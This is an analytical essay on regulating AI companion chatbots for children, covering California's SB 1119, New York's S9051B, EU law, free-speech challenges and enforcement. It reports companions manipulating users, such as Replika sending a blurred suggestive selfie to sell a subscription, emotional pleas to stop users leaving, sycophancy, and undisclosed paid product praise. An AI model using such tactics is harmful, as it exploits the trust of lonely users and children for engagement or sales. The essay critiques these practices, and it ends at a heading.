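Figueroa accepts that the problem extends beyond children and argues for keeping advertising out of companions' conversations with all users. People turn to a companion for comfort or company and interpret what it says accordingly. A sales message in the same caring tone exploits this, even if every word about the product is true. In one of Figueroa's examples, a user admits to low self-esteem, and the companion sympathizes, then recommends a beauty product.

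Figueroa's main case comes from the researcher Claire Boine, who tested Replika in friendship mode. Within three minutes of Boine downloading the app, and after sixteen messages, the companion said that it missed Boine and offered to send a selfie. The app then showed a blurred, suggestive picture and an invitation to subscribe to see it clearly.

Figueroa finds support in existing law. The FTC acted in 1997 against the Joe Camel campaign, which promoted cigarettes with a cartoon character, and Figueroa reads this as an objection to disguising a sales message as children's play. An American law on online shopping targets sellers who slip in an offer from another company just after a customer has paid. European consumer law considers it misleading to conceal the commercial purpose of a message if this is likely to affect what people buy. Figueroa first calls for a ban on undisclosed promotion,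 but later proposes keeping any advertising out of the dialogue and the companion's persona. The later proposal would presumably rule out the praise for the racing game even if the companion disclosed the payment.

The weakness of relying on users' expectations is that they can change. If companions carried advertising for ten years, users might come to expect it, as radio listeners expect a presenter to read out a sponsor's message. The best reply is that the companies themselves create the expectation of care. Replika markets itself as "The AI companion who cares", and a company that attracts customers by promising care has little right to complain when people hold it to that promise. A nine-year-old's idea of a friend is also unlikely to change because industry practice does.

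ITIF disagrees with restrictions of this kind, partly because it considers parasocial relationships normal. Children love Elmo from *Sesame Street*, millions of adults are devoted to Taylor Swift, and by some estimates up to 51 percent of Americans have had a parasocial relationship. It also argues that imagined relationships can give young people a safe way to explore who they are.

All of this can be true without counting against a limit on selling. The FCC objected to companies using children's love of Fred Flintstone to sell cereal during his own show, not to the love itself. A television character like Elmo also cannot detect when a particular child is about to switch off the television. ITIF itself recognises a problem with a companion that becomes "sad" or "emotionally distant" when a user doesn't log in every day, though it would leave the remedy to parental controls.

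ITIF also argues that sycophancy is too vague to regulate, since what one user considers flattery another considers politeness. This is a serious objection to a law that simply bans "excessive" sycophancy. But ITIF cites Anthropic's finding that 9 percent of its chatbot's answers were sycophantic, and suggests letting parents restrict sycophantic language. Both the measurement and the restriction require a usable definition. ITIF also points to a study in which users preferred sycophantic models even when the advice was bad, and treats this as a reason not to regulate them. For children, this preference is at least as good a reason to worry. A rule against paid promotion in a companion's voice would not need to define sycophancy.

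ITIF's strongest argument is that advertising pays for services that families would otherwise have to buy, and that poorer children would lose most without it. *COPPAcalypse?* provides some evidence. In January 2020, after a settlement with the FTC over children's privacy, YouTube began limiting personalisation on videos made for children. The study followed 5,066 leading American channels and compared those that made children's videos with the rest. The children's channels produced 18 percent less content, a smaller proportion of it was original, and their views fell by 20 percent.

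Those losses are large enough to take seriously, but besides limiting personalised advertising, YouTube removed features such as playlists and notifications to subscribers, which would have reduced views even if advertising income had stayed the same. Chatbot companies may also be able to use revenue from adults to cover the cost of serving teenagers. OpenAI in effect does this already, since it gives teenagers free access to ChatGPT and shows no advertisements to accounts it identifies as theirs. A small company whose users were nearly all teenagers would not have that revenue.

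ITIF wants companies to disclose sponsored content in a chatbot's replies, as search engines and influencers must. This rule would apply directly to the paid praise for the game. But ITIF argues against warning labels because most people ignore them and children do not always understand them, and the same objections could also apply to disclosures.

Figueroa's proposal faces another objection, which ITIF does not raise. If a companion carries no advertising, its provider has to earn money some other way, most obviously from subscriptions, and so has more reason to make the companion suggest upgrades and plead with users to stay. The proposal would probably cover a sales pitch for the paid plan in the companion's own voice, but not a plea to stay that mentions no product.

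*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026) addresses the plea more directly. It suggests extending existing limits on nudges, such as design features that encourage children to stay online, to "relational nudges" that work through a chatbot's language, personality and simulated emotions. It also warns against relying only on access restrictions, and describes designs that give conversations natural stopping points and have the companion encourage users to reconnect with people offline. Under such a rule, the companion would have to let Leo go to bed, but the provider could still offer him the paid plan on a separate, labelled screen.

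## Which advertising rules have been carried into laws on chatbots?

California now requires companion chatbots to label the advertisements they show to children, and limits how children's data can be used to target those advertisements. It has not adopted television's ban on using characters children trust to sell to them. New York's new chatbot law restricts features that make a chatbot seem like a friend, such as flattery and claims to have feelings, but has no rule on advertising.

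American chatbot laws seem less likely to keep advertising out of a child's relationship with a chatbot than to limit the relationship itself, whether or not anyone is selling something. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared the laws that twelve states had passed by the start of September 2026. They found four common themes, none of which was advertising: telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to users in crisis, and stopping chatbots from posing as therapists or other professionals. More laws may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year.

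### How California's advertising rules changed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, and its main rules for children take effect on 1 July 2027. These rules protect users under 18, and a company that does not establish its users' ages must apply most of them to everyone. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. This definition excludes customer-service chatbots, video game characters and standalone voice-activated devices, according to *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing. The law would probably not cover Alexa's spoken product suggestions, for example.

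The committee analysed the bill as it stood in June. The final text, which the bill tracker GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 1119* (2026), is weaker on every point about selling.

| | June version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising during chats | Companies must prevent chatbots from facilitating product advertisements | Advertising is legal if it has a label and follows the limits on targeting |
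| Asking for money | Companies must prevent chatbots from soliciting gifts or other spending | The rule covers only spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship" |
| Targeting | No targeting of advertisements with data about a child, "as specified" | No targeting with personal information from chats, but several kinds of data remain available |

The June bill's rule on targeting may already have had exceptions that the committee's summary left out. The rule on advertising during chats changed more clearly, from prohibiting product advertisements to regulating how they are presented.

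Under the final law, a company may choose an advertisement using the child's age, approximate location and device, and any interest in goods or services the child has expressed in the current session. It may not use this information to build a profile of the child. If Maya, the nine-year-old in the earlier example, tells her companion that she loves racing games, the company may show her an advertisement for one in that session. If she says she feels ugly, the company may not use that to show her a beauty product, because she has not expressed an interest in any goods or services. This restriction partly addresses Kopp's complaint about inferences that a company acts on and then discards.

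California also prohibits companies from selling personal information they collect from children through a companion chatbot, and allows them to use it only for a few purposes, such as providing the service and keeping users safe. This appears to rule out using a child's chats to target advertisements on the company's other services, as Meta does with adults' chats.

The rules on targeting, labels and the sale of data are flat prohibitions or requirements, but a company need only take "reasonable measures" to prevent the listed behaviour in what the chatbot itself says. This difference makes some sense, because a company decides which advertisements to sell but cannot fully predict what a language model will write.

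### Could the companion still sell the game?

California's law will prohibit the companion's unlabelled, paid praise for the racing game. But the law does not specify where a labelled advertisement must appear or whose voice it may use. The companion could perhaps tell Maya that she would love the game, as long as the word "Advertisement" appeared beside the message, whereas television's ban on host-selling applies even to labelled advertisements.

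The law's rule on advertising during chats also exempts recommendations that a user explicitly requests. This makes sense for ordinary advice, because a child who asks which running shoes to buy should get an answer that names some. But the exemption could become a loophole if someone has paid for the recommendation. A separate section requires a label on "any advertising displayed to a child user", with no exception for requests, so a paid recommendation probably still needs a label. However, the law does not define advertising, and a company might argue that an answer to a question is not advertising.

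A label is weak protection in either case, as the book experiments by Salvi and colleagues suggest.

The companion's pitch for its own paid plan is probably legal under the final law, because the relationship would continue without the purchase. The companion would violate the law if it told Maya it would have to leave unless she subscribed. The June version would have prohibited both pitches, if selling a subscription counts as soliciting an expenditure. The amendment therefore helped companies that depend on subscriptions more than those that depend on outside advertisers.

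### From a ballot measure to a bill

SB 1119 grew partly out of an attempt to bypass the legislature with a ballot measure. According to the Assembly committee, Newsom had vetoed a bill in 2025 that would have prohibited offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. The bill's sponsor, the children's media group Common Sense Media, then joined with OpenAI to propose a ballot measure on chatbots. Child safety advocates and other groups criticised both the measure and how its backers had proposed it, and the two organisations halted it. SB 1119 and a parallel bill built on their proposed framework.

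Connecticut has since adopted an approach close to the one Newsom vetoed. Tobey and colleagues explain that a company there may not offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Most states require only reasonable measures, such as steps to prevent emotional dependence or the use of points and rewards to keep a child talking.

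Utah regulated advertising in chatbots before California did, but only in those that offer mental-health support. Under its 2025 law, such a chatbot may advertise a product in conversation only if it identifies the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship or business connection. The company may not use what a person types to choose the product or tailor the pitch. This rule protects adults as well as children, and it is stricter than California's, which lets a company use interests a child has just expressed. But Utah lets the company use the conversation to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself, so its law, like California's, is more lenient when a provider advertises its own service.

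Congress has not passed a comparable law. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the Safeguarding Adolescents from Exploitative Bots Act, a bill that a House committee approved as part of a larger package. Its main provisions cover disclosure, breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use and mental-health safeguards. Levy's Associated Press article *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI. Some states passed laws in 2026 that bar targeted advertising to teenagers, according to Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors' Privacy in 2026* (2026), but these laws differ in scope.

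### New York restricts the relationship

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. The text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not provide to minors, or to anyone whose age they have not checked. Several of the twelve deal with suicide, drugs, secrecy or sexual material. Six others restrict the ways in which a chatbot can act like a friend. It may not:

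- suggest that it is human or alive, or that it experiences human emotions
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
- offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them
- flatter the user or engage in sycophancy
- ask about the user's emotions, or comment on them, beyond responding directly to what the user wrote
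- use information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters that it learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its text and the Associated Press. The blog post *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) mentions a news report that gave the date as 1 June 2027. It also warns that a memo attached to the governor's approval might change the date.

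New York's definition of a companion is much broader than California's. It covers any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation in ordinary language, so it appears to include general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT as well as apps marketed as friends. The exemptions are narrow. For example, a research or technical assistant is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics.

The bill was in some ways stricter when Senator Gonzalez introduced it in January. The original text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have barred chatbots from using "I", "my" and "me" to describe themselves and from playing any character. The final law bars a character only if the chatbot suggests that it is human, alive or has emotions, so a chatbot may be allowed to speak as Scooby-Doo if it doesn't claim to be happy. The January text prohibited flattery only when the chatbot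 put it above the user's safety, but the legislature removed that condition.

### What the New York law would stop

New York's law would clearly prohibit the companion's plea, "Please don't go yet. I'll miss you", because it appeals to emotion and suggests that the companion has feelings. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary for businesses, reports that the bill sponsor's memo described chatbots simulating sadness when young users leave.

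New York also prohibits the companion from telling Leo, who is fifteen, which party it would vote for, because that would be a personal opinion. Advertising law has no real equivalent, because nobody is selling anything. The ban applies whether or not the company has a stake in the answer, and it also covers opinions on poems and football teams. A chatbot's opinion of a poem seems unlikely to harm a fifteen-year-old, but banning all opinions spares regulators from having to decide which ones are harmful.

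The friend-like chatbot in the experiment by Kim and colleagues would break several of these rules. Teenagers trusted it more than the neutral chatbot, so New York's law addresses features that plausibly give a chatbot influence over a child. But they also found it more helpful, so restricting these features to reduce the risk may also remove some of what they liked.

Brinsa gives two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, of how far the law might reach. If a chatbot tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that," the message might count as encouragement or as prohibited flattery. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts, the law might bar the chatbot from using what it knows about the allergy to warn the child. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could force companies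 to restrict tutoring and homework tools.

The homework reminder in the earlier example could run into the same difficulty. If Maya mentioned her maths test on Monday, her companion might break the law by bringing it up on Wednesday to urge her to study, depending on whether a school test counts as a matter "personal to the user". The memory rule makes a chatbot less able to exploit a child's worries by making it forget them, but this also removes some of the most useful things it could do.

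California has a better rule on this point. It requires companies to turn off memory of earlier conversations by default and lets a parent turn it on. The law does not count information needed for the child's safety as memory, so the chatbot could warn about the peanuts. For users aged 16 and 17, a company may turn memory on by default if it has effective safeguards, for instance against returning to risky topics.

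New York borrowed wording from advertising law for its rules on chatbots. Companies may not mislead minors about a chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature", and the test is whether its output has the "capacity or tendency to deceive" minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones. American courts long used almost the same words about deceptive advertisements, to protect buyers who were not careful or well informed. FTC staff made a similar argument about young children in 1978. New York's attorney general may extend the rules to other features that are deceptive to minors, and could perhaps use this power against hidden paid recommendations.

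### California's limits on the relationship

California also restricts the relationship between child and chatbot, but more selectively. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, simulating romantic interest in a child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. They must also try to stop it from discouraging the child from taking breaks, or from claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship. The rule on claims of special understanding would cover "I understand better than your brother", a line that Pilyoung Kim reported.

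In California, a child may by default use a companion chatbot for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the company may not send push notifications. Only a parent can change these settings. The closest precedent in advertising law is the American limit on minutes of advertising in children's programmes. California limits how long a child can talk to the chatbot, but not how many advertisements the company may show in that time.

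### Two attempts to define flattery

According to the Assembly committee, the June version of SB 1119 defined a chatbot as sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". The chatbot was "excessively sycophantic" if this validation was likely to have the substantial effect of subverting or impairing the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The final law drops both definitions and refers instead to "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

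The final wording is easier to apply because an inspector can read a conversation and judge whether the praise fits. Under the June definition, the inspector would also have had to determine whether agreement kept users coming back and impaired their choices, which they could not do from one conversation. But the final wording is about praise, and a chatbot can be sycophantic without praising anyone. For example, if a teenager says that a friend deserves to be ignored, the reply "You're right to cut her off" contains no praise but may still do harm.

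The committee cited evidence that this kind of agreement matters. In a study by Stanford computer scientists, AI systems validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people did. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more convinced that they were right. California's final law still covers the most dangerous cases, such as encouraging disordered eating or self-harm, but it no longer seems to cover a chatbot that sides with a user in a quarrel.

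New York prohibits both flattery and sycophancy but defines neither. This avoids the gap in California's wording but creates more uncertainty, since "Good question" might count as flattery. ITIF's objection that what one user considers flattery another considers politeness applies more strongly to New York's rule than to California's, which at least includes a test of whether the praise is out of proportion.

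### What both strategies may miss

The book experiments showed that a chatbot can sell without having a friendship with the user. Praising a book is different from flattering the reader, so New York's law might not restrict much of this selling if the chatbot did not present its praise as a personal opinion. California would require a label but has no rule against disparaging the alternatives.

Shopping assistants may escape both laws. New York exempts chatbots that can only provide information about a business's products, and California excludes customer-service chatbots. An advertiser's chatbot, like those that Snap places among a user's chat threads, might therefore be free to flatter a child if it talks only about what the advertiser sells. Legislators presumably wanted to exempt chatbots that track parcels, but the exemptions partly reverse the logic of advertising law, which is strictest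 when someone is selling something.

The most effective tactic that De Freitas and colleagues tested for keeping users who say goodbye was to promise them one more thing. California's rule against discouraging breaks would probably cover this. New York's rules might not, because the tactic works through curiosity rather than emotion, and New York prohibits optimising for engagement only when this overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails.

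### Rules that already apply in Europe

The European Union has no law specifically on children's companions, but several of its general rules apply to them. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits advertisements that directly urge children to buy a product or to persuade their parents to buy it. The prohibition applies in every medium, and a regulator does not need to show that the advertisement influenced any child. If the companion told Maya to ask her father for the paid plan, the company would probably break this rule. Praise for a racing game would be harder to challenge under the same rule, as was Cayla the doll's praise for *The Little Mermaid*. European law on hidden advertising could still apply if someone had paid for the praise.

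The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. Like California, it still allows advertisements that match what the child is looking at. The rule was written for services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and video sites, so it covers Snapchat or Instagram more clearly than a standalone app in which a child talks privately to a chatbot.

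Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The company need not have intended the distortion, so the ban could cover a chatbot's plea for a child to stay even if the plea emerged from training and nobody wrote it. But a regulator would struggle to show that one unwanted game or one late night is significant harm, so the ban is more likely to matter for a companion chatbot that isolates a child or encourages self-harm.

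The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which is not yet law. In 2025 it consulted the public on problems such as manipulative design, influencer marketing and unfair personalisation. The Act could include a rule on companion chatbots, since neither the directive on buying nor the Digital Services Act covers a chatbot that makes a child feel guilty for leaving.

### Advertising rules and their counterparts

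Some older advertising rules need no chatbot version because they already apply to any medium. Quebec's ban, for example, should cover chatbots, although a court would have to decide when a reply written for one user is "directed at" children. The table compares the main advertising rules with the nearest rule for chatbots.

| Advertising rule | Nearest rule for chatbots |
|---|---|
| Separate commercials clearly from programmes (US television) | Labels on advertisements shown to children (California); labels and disclosure of sponsors in mental-health chatbots (Utah) |
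| No selling by a programme's own character (US television) | None. California bars only requests for spending framed as necessary to keep the relationship |
| No advertising directed at children (Quebec, Sweden) | None in the new chatbot laws. Quebec's own ban should apply |
| Limits on advertising minutes (US television) | None on advertising. California limits time spent in conversation |
| No directly urging children to buy (EU, Norway) | The same rule applies to chatbots there. No general equivalent in California or New York |
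| No exploiting children's trust in parents, teachers or others (European broadcasting law) | Partial: no claimed relationships or authority roles (New York), no claims of special understanding (California) |
| No profiled advertising to minors (EU online platforms) | Limits on targeting with children's data (California) |
| No cartoon characters in marketing for unhealthy food (Chile) | None on selling. New York bars characters that claim to be alive or to have emotions |
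| No advertising of unhealthy food at certain hours or online (Chile, Britain) | None specific to chatbots. Britain's ban on paid online advertising may apply |

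## Would limits on persuasive chatbots survive free-speech challenges, and could they be enforced?

American courts would probably let a state ban hidden advertising in a child's conversations with a chatbot. A ban on the chatbot's opinions, flattery and pleas to keep talking is more likely to fail, because it restricts noncommercial speech. Either ban would be hard to enforce, since the conversations are private and differ for each child.

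### Advertisements in a minor's chat

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, but it protects commercial speech less than other speech. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980), when it struck down New York's ban on advertisements that promoted the use of electricity. A court takes four steps:

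1. It asks whether the speech concerns something lawful and is not misleading. If the speech fails on either count, the state may ban it.
2. It asks whether the government has a substantial interest in restricting the speech.
3. It asks whether the restriction directly advances that interest.
4. It asks whether the restriction goes further than necessary. Later decisions require a reasonable fit, not the mildest rule anyone can think of.

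Suppose a state bans all advertising inside chatbot conversations with users under 18, much as California's bill would have done in June 2026. The companion's paid but unlabelled praise for a racing game would lose free-speech protection at the first step because it misleads both Maya, who is nine, and Leo, who is fifteen, about why the companion recommends the game.

Labelled advertisements are harder to ban. The state could argue, as FTC staff did in the 1970s, that any advertisement misleads a child too young to understand its purpose. That argument would not cover Leo, so the court would have to go on to the other steps in his case. It would almost certainly accept that protecting minors from exploitation is a substantial interest. At the third step, the state would need evidence that the ban reduces a real harm. It could cite the book experiments, in which chatbots sold effectively even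 with labels. The company would reply that the participants were adults and that Leo already sees advertisements for the same games in online videos.

Massachusetts lost at the fourth step in *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001). The state had banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. The Supreme Court accepted that this would help protect children, but struck the rule down because in some cities it would have kept the advertisements from adults almost everywhere. A chatbot company that knows a user's age can withhold advertisements from minors alone, so a ban on advertising in minors' chats would fit its purpose better than a ban on billboards. A rule against selling in the companion's own voice would be narrower still, and so safer from a legal challenge. Television's ban on host-selling is only weak support for such a rule, because American courts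 let the government regulate broadcasters more closely than other speakers.

States can usually require advertisers to disclose plain facts, so California's rule that companies must label advertisements would probably survive a free-speech challenge. Mandatory warnings are legally riskier. A federal judge blocked a Colorado law that required social media companies to tell minors about the health effects of using their platforms (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). A state that required companion chatbots to carry a warning that they harm children could expect a similar challenge.

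### When nothing is for sale

The companion's suggestion that Maya upgrade to the paid plan is commercial speech because it proposes a purchase. Its plea, "Please don't go yet. I'll miss you," is harder to classify because it proposes no purchase. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp.* (1983), a case about mailed pamphlets on contraceptives, the Supreme Court considered whether a message is an advertisement, refers to a product and has an economic motive, and said that the motive is not enough by itself. The provider may earn money when Maya stays, but the plea does not look like an advertisement. A state could reply that the companion is the product and the plea promotes it. That is a fair description of the business, but a court might worry that the same reasoning would make every television cliffhanger commercial speech.

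Leo's companion is even further from commerce when it tells him which party it would vote for. If a chatbot's words count as speech at all, its political opinions are the kind of speech that American courts protect most.

When a law restricts non-commercial speech because of its content, courts normally apply strict scrutiny. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the rule is as narrow as possible, and it usually loses. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) and struck down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. It held that games are protected speech and that children have free-speech rights. A state may protect children from harm, the court said, but has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". California argued that games are different because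 the player takes part, but the court replied that good books draw readers in too.

California's evidence also failed. Its studies showed a correlation between violent games and aggression, but the effects were small and similar to those of cartoons. The court said the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous proof was not enough. The Canadian majority in *Irwin Toy* had taken nearly the opposite view, allowing the legislature to choose when the science was disputed.

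New York would have trouble meeting the *Brown* standard for some of its rules. The experiments on emotional farewells tested only adults, and the teenagers who rated a friend-like chatbot never talked to it. The state has a much stronger case for its rules on self-harm and on secrecy from adults, where the possible harm is serious and the restriction is narrower.

*Brown* may not settle the matter, though. Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, agreed only that California's law was too vague, and warned against assuming that a new technology is just like an old one. A chatbot, unlike a video game, can remember what a child confided last week. But vagueness is also a problem for New York's law. Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who said the law leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

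### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

All of this assumes that the First Amendment covers what a chatbot produces. In the best-known case on that question, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of Florida teenager Sewell Setzer III sued the company after his death. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words.

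In May 2025, the judge let most of the case continue. The judge accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but said it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and declined to rule at that stage that they were. The judge also allowed product liability claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed.

The order left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbots, though news reports described it as denying that protection. It was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, which other courts need not follow. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed it.

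The California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1119 starts from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as protected expression. Justice Barrett wrote in a concurrence that the protection might weaken if an AI system made those choices without carrying out a person's decision. The committee's staff applied this to language models, whose output developers do not decide in advance. They concluded that a state may stop an AI that is "operating on its own".

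Oddly, under this reasoning, a plea to stay that emerged from training by accident would have less protection than the same plea written by an executive to keep children online. If the executive had written a sales pitch instead, a court could at least treat it as commercial speech. The staff also quote a legal article by Volokh and colleagues, which points out that people sometimes craft a model's output to express their own views and that courts would struggle to decide how much human involvement is enough.

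The argument also leaves out the listener. Even if a chatbot has no rights, Leo has some right to receive information and ideas, and he asked for the companion's opinion. The staff doubted that courts would extend this right to text from a machine designed to keep a child engaged. That doubt is reasonable when the chatbot pleads with him to stay, but less so when it answers his question about an election or health. Leo has very little interest in receiving hidden advertisements, so his right as a listener is a weak objection to banning them.

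### The argument that these are rules about product design

Supporters of New York's law avoid the speech question by treating a chatbot as a product. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) describes the bill as stopping companies from providing unsafe features. On this view, telling a company not to build a companion that simulates affection is like telling a toy maker not to use parts small enough for a baby to swallow.

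The comparison works better for some rules than others. An inspector can check a time limit or a ban on push notifications without reading the conversation. The same is roughly true of a rule that switches memory off. But New York defines most of its unsafe features by the chatbot's "outputs", such as those framed as personal opinions. An official would have to read these outputs and judge their meaning, and courts generally treat a law that requires this as a restriction on content. California's limits on time and memory therefore seem safer from a free-speech challenge than New York's rule against opinions, although a company could still argue that limits on conversation restrict speech.

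Lower courts have disagreed on how to treat such laws for social media. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against designs and features that companies know can have harmful effects, finding that it would prohibit a substantial amount of protected speech (Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025)). In March 2026, a federal appeals court overturned much of an order that had blocked California's 2022 code on how online services treat minors and their data (Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice’s Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026)). The trade group NetChoice brought both challenges.

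No one seems to have sued over New York's chatbot law in the weeks after the governor signed it. In November 2026, NetChoice sued over the state's SAFE for Kids Act, a social media law (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*), and over its warning labels for social media. California faced a suit over its own social media warnings in October.

The closest challenge to a generative AI law came from xAI, which sued to block Minnesota's ban on tools that create fake nude images. In September 2026, a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the company was likely to win on free speech (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). A company that plans to challenge New York's chatbot law before it takes effect on 1 January 2027 would be wise to sue soon.

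### Inspecting conversations nobody else sees

Regulators cannot record a private conversation the way they record a television commercial. They have several substitutes, all of them imperfect.

Inspectors could open test accounts posing as children, which exposes no real child's conversations. New York's rules make this fairly easy because they let a company take a user's word that he or she is a minor. But a new account has no history, and a companion may behave differently with a child it has talked to for months. Inspectors could also miss rare behaviour. If a companion makes an unlabelled sales pitch in one conversation out of 200, an inspector who runs 100 conversations has a 61 percent chance of seeing none. The inspector would need about 600 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Software posing as children could hold that many conversations at little expense,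 but it may not talk the way a lonely eleven-year-old does.

Retained logs would show what the companion said to real children, including those it had a lot of information about. They are also the most intrusive evidence, because they contain what children said about their health, friends and parents. The June version of California's bill would have required companies, by default, to delete a child's conversation within 48 hours, so a plea that kept Maya up on Monday night could be gone by Thursday. New York restricts the chatbot's use of older personal information but does not generally require companies to delete it. As a compromise, companies could keep a small random sample of conversations with the names removed, but a child's story can still identify the child, and a small sample, like test accounts, can miss rare events.

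An auditor can examine a company's tests, settings and internal complaints, which conversations alone don't reveal. Levy reports that California's signed law requires an independent audit. Under the June version, audits would be annual, starting 180 days after the attorney general adopts rules for them. The reports would go to the attorney general but stay confidential, and qualified researchers could study anonymised and combined data. These limits protect children and trade secrets, but they give outsiders much less information than Chile's television archive gave researchers there. A company may also change its model many times between annual audits.

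Incident reports depend on somebody noticing a problem. California's June bill provided for a public system in which anyone could report a risk to the company and read other people's reports, and New York's attorney general must run a website for complaints. Parents will report a chatbot that discusses suicide with their child, but they are less likely to report one that steered their child towards a racing game, since even adults often miss it. Reporting also requires someone to read the child's chats. For linked accounts, the June bill would also require the company to alert a parent within 12 hours if a child faced a substantial risk of harm. Such an alert could save a life, but children who know about it may stop confiding in the chatbot, and some of them have nobody safer to tell.

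Regulators could also control what companies train a chatbot to do. In a December 2025 letter, 42 attorneys general asked 13 AI companies to keep revenue goals separate from decisions about model safety, and to train the people who rate a model's answers to recognise sycophancy. A binding rule might prohibit rewarding a model for longer conversations with children. Inspectors could check compliance from company records without reading any chats. Because the rule would regulate how a company builds a product, it should be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than a list of forbidden remarks.

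Such a duty would still miss unintended influence, such as the sycophancy that develops when a company rewards a model for answers people like. It would also miss cases where the company instructs the model after training to promote certain products, as in the book experiments. Inspectors would also have to examine those instructions and compare them with the answers given to test accounts.

### Age checks, audits and penalties

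New York and California rely on different people to make their laws work. The California column shows the bill as it stood in June 2026.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| How a company learns a user's age | It chooses a reasonable method of age assurance | The user's device sends an age bracket |
| Independent audits | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $25,000 per violation | $5,000 per child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional, for each violation |
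| Who can sue | The attorney general | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm or their parents |

In New York, a company may offer the restricted features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. Asking users to tick a box is not enough. The company must offer a choice of methods, including one that needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and must delete the information afterwards. These protections are sensible, but adults must still pass an age check to use a chatbot companion that expresses opinions.

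The Supreme Court made age checks easier to defend in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). By six votes to three, it upheld a Texas law requiring age verification on websites where more than a third of the content was sexual material harmful to minors. The court applied a milder test than strict scrutiny because minors have no right to see this material and the burden on adults was incidental. That reasoning fits New York's rule on sexually explicit chats but fits the rules on flattery and opinions badly, because states have no general power to keep flattery and opinions from minors. A court might therefore uphold an age check for explicit chats but reject one for the other features.

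The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York business group on an earlier version of the bill, argued that the age check contradicted the bill's own standard. The law treats a user as a minor only if the company has "actual knowledge" that the user is one. But the two parts can fit together. A company that does not check ages is barred from offering the features, while one that checks properly and mistakes a fifteen-year-old for an adult has probably complied, so Leo could lose the law's protection without anyone breaking the law.

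California's system, which starts in 2027, requires less of each user. A parent setting up a child's phone or computer can enter the child's age, and the device sends apps only an age range: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. Apps must treat this range as the main evidence of the user's age. Users don't have to show any company their face or passport, but the age range is wrong whenever a child borrows a parent's tablet.

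Per-violation penalties can add up quickly. The June version of California's rules would have allowed up to $50 million in penalties if a company negligently broke one rule with 10,000 children. New York's law does not say whether each message, child or feature counts as a separate violation, so its maximum penalty is hard to predict. A court can also order a company to give up its profits and destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data, which may worry an AI company more than a fine. But enforcement depends on one office having the staff and the will to sue. According to Bot Mutiny, the New York bill originally let injured users sue for punitive damages.

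### Cases under older laws

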